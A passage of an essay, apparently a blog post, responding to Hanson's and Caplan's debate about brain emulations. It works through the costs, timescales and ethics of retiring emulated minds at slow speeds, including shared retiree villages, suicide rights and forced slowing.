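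Caplan replied that this research covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and feared execution, produced a bomb quickly. He also argued that slave owners often offered rewards as well as punishments because an owner who doesn't know what a slave can do will set some quotas too high and punish people for failing at the impossible. Owners of ems would rarely make that mistake, because most workers would be copies of a few people whose abilities the owners could measure precisely.

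The point about measurement is good, and Hanson's comparison with today's top performers doesn't answer it, because those people can quit. The Soviet bomb is weaker evidence because it is a single case and many of the scientists also believed their country needed the weapon.

None of this gives anyone a reason to hurt a retiree, which has no work to speed up. But an employer could, at little expense, threaten to withhold retirement from workers, and by Caplan's reasoning the threat would work only if some of them really did lose it. Retirement might then be comfortable for those who got it but far from assured. Caplan doesn't expect much of this cruelty, because he thinks owners would choose docile minds to copy.

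### One retiree alone

A spur that retires alone on the 1 percent levy runs at 1/13,000 of human speed. To the spur, a day passes in under seven seconds, and an economy that doubles monthly doubles every three and a half minutes.

If the em era lasts two years, the spur gets 81 minutes of experience. It could spend them in a beautiful virtual garden, listening to music or thinking over its last job. It could also write to a human. A letter that took ten minutes of the spur's experience would take three months of real time to write, and if the human answered a day later, the reply would seem to the spur to arrive within seconds. In two years, the spur could exchange about eight letters if it did nothing else.

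An hour and twenty minutes alone in a pleasant place is good, and most people would take it over nothing. Loneliness becomes a serious problem only if the retirement lasts much longer. Over a century the spur would experience 2.8 days alone, and over ten thousand years more than nine months, which is a long time to go without a conversation at normal speed.

The spur doesn't have to be alone, though. Hanson thinks filling a virtual world with intelligent characters would usually be prohibitively expensive, because each one needs about as much computing as the mind it entertains. But other retired spurs already have computing of their own, so introducing them to each other takes almost no more if they run at the same speed.

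### A village at one speed

Suppose ten thousand retirees live together at 1/13,000 of human speed. They would use about 77 percent as much computing in total as one mind at human speed, which would cost about $470,000 a year at 2015 prices if Carlsmith's median estimate is right. Storing their memory on disk would cost more, between $600,000 and $6 million a year.

Living in a village would make slow retirees much less like ghosts. Hanson's ghosts never gather in gangs or cities, but these retirees could hold meetings, fall in love, run a newspaper and argue over who should be mayor. A villager could be important to the other villagers without mattering to anyone outside. If a villager's fund failed, the others could keep that villager at their speed by each slowing down by about one part in ten thousand. Without that help, the villager might drop to the next speed class down, where an eight-hour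 evening for its friends would feel like one hour to it.

However, building a community takes time. During a two-year em era, the villagers would have only 81 minutes together, and ten years of village life would take 130,000 calendar years. For a short retirement, the best companions are people the retiree already knows, such as a work team whose members retire together.

A faster village would be much better and would still need little computing. At one-hundredth of human speed, ten thousand retirees would need a tenth as much as a single worker at speed 1,000, and they would share one year of life per calendar century. Where memory is the main expense, it makes sense for them to spend a little more on speed and have far more of a life together.

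### One year now or a thousand slow years

An emulated mind with one year of experience left might be able to choose between living it over one calendar year at human speed and living it over a thousand calendar years at a thousandth of that speed. The blog post *The Value of Time* (2015) raises a related puzzle, about people whose lives could be sped up, for theories of welfare that measure good things by how long they last on the clock.

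Measured by clock time, the slow life is a thousand times as long and its pleasures would be worth a thousand times as much, but the two lives are equal in experienced time. An em that gave clock time only a 1 percent chance of being the right measure would still expect the slow life to contain 11 times as much pleasure, because it would have a 1 percent chance of a thousandfold gain.

Danger changes this result. At Caplan's illustrative risk of about 40 percent a year, the em could expect 9.4 months of experience from the fast life and 17.5 hours from the slow one. Even in clock time, the slow life would last only two years on average, so the em would need to be about 39 percent confident that clock time is the right measure before the slow life looked better. If the risk were only one in a thousand a year, the slow life would still provide less experience, about 7.6 months on average, and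 the em would have roughly a 37 percent chance of surviving to the end of it.

An em that chooses the fast year can spend it with human friends, finish a project and say goodbye. In the slow life, almost three calendar years pass between one morning and the next. A month of experience takes 83 calendar years, so the language would change and the em might need lessons several times in its year to follow the news. It would also find out what happened over the next thousand years, which some people would give up a great deal to know. An em with living friends should probably choose the fast year, but one that has no living friends and expects a safe and interesting future has good reasons to choose the slow one.

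### Wanting to end, and being slowed by force

The right to suicide that Hanson expects ems to have would be hard for a slow mind to use well. If the law required a week to think it over, a calendar week would give a retiree running at 1/13,000 of human speed only 47 seconds, while a week of its own experience would take 249 years.

In *Desire, time and ethical weight*, Bostrom (2006) argues that a desire has more ethical weight the longer it is held, measured in subjective time. If a retiree running at one-thousandth of human speed has been asking to die for ten calendar years, it has wanted this for less than four subjective days. A guardian who looked only at the dates could mistake a brief low mood for a settled decision.

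It would be better to pause the retiree as soon as it asks, then run it at human speed for a few days, with somebody to talk to, before anyone deletes it. One day at human speed costs as much as 35 years of its normal computing, so its own fund couldn't easily pay for this and a pool of retirees would have to cover it. An em could also leave instructions before it retires, while it still has time to think.

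An em would find it hard to know what it was choosing. Hanson suggests that ems can get a good picture of their future by watching older copies of themselves in the same jobs. This works for careers but not for slow retirement, because a worker running at 1,000 times human speed lives 114 years while a retired copy at one-thousandth of human speed lives its first hour. Most workers would have to decide about retiring before any copy they knew had finished its first afternoon of retirement.

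Slowing a mind against its will is a different wrong from deleting it, because the victim may keep every hour of experience it would have had but loses its place in the world. An em forced from human speed to one-thousandth for one day of its own experience would return to find that nearly three years had passed, and that its children had grown or its partner had remarried. If votes depended on speed, a government could also remove 99.9 percent of an opponent's vote by slowing it by a factor of a thousand, while truthfully saying that it had killed nobody.

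Most forced slowing would probably happen because a worker could no longer pay for its speed and chose to run slowly rather than be deleted. That choice is real, and having it is better than not. But choosing the better of two bad options doesn't show that the em finds a slow life satisfactory, or that an employer who made the copy has treated it fairly.

### Whether a token life is enough

A copy-maker who pays the 1 percent levy can say that none of its spurs ever dies. This sounds much more generous than saying that each will get 81 minutes over the next two years, although both describe the same retirement. The first description could do harm if it encouraged people to make copies they would otherwise have thought it wrong to make.

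The levy's harm depends on what the maker would have done without it. One reader of Caplan's post on Econlib imagined switching on an emulated chef, asking it for a recipe and switching it off, and doubted that most people would call this murder. A maker who agrees feels no guilt for the levy to relieve, so a law requiring it would give that maker's spurs something instead of nothing. The levy is more dangerous when the maker feels uneasy, because that maker might otherwise have made fewer spurs or provided for them better.

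A promise stated in experienced hours would be harder to keep in name only. A maker could promise each spur one good day in company, running fast enough to talk to somebody. The 1 percent levy pays for only 4.8 minutes at first, so the fund would have to grow three-hundredfold while the spur waited in storage. If the fund doubled every month, with computing prices steady and storage nearly free, that would take a little over eight months. If it doubled every 15 years, the wait would be about 123 years, and a maker who was serious about the promise would have to set aside much more than 1 percent.
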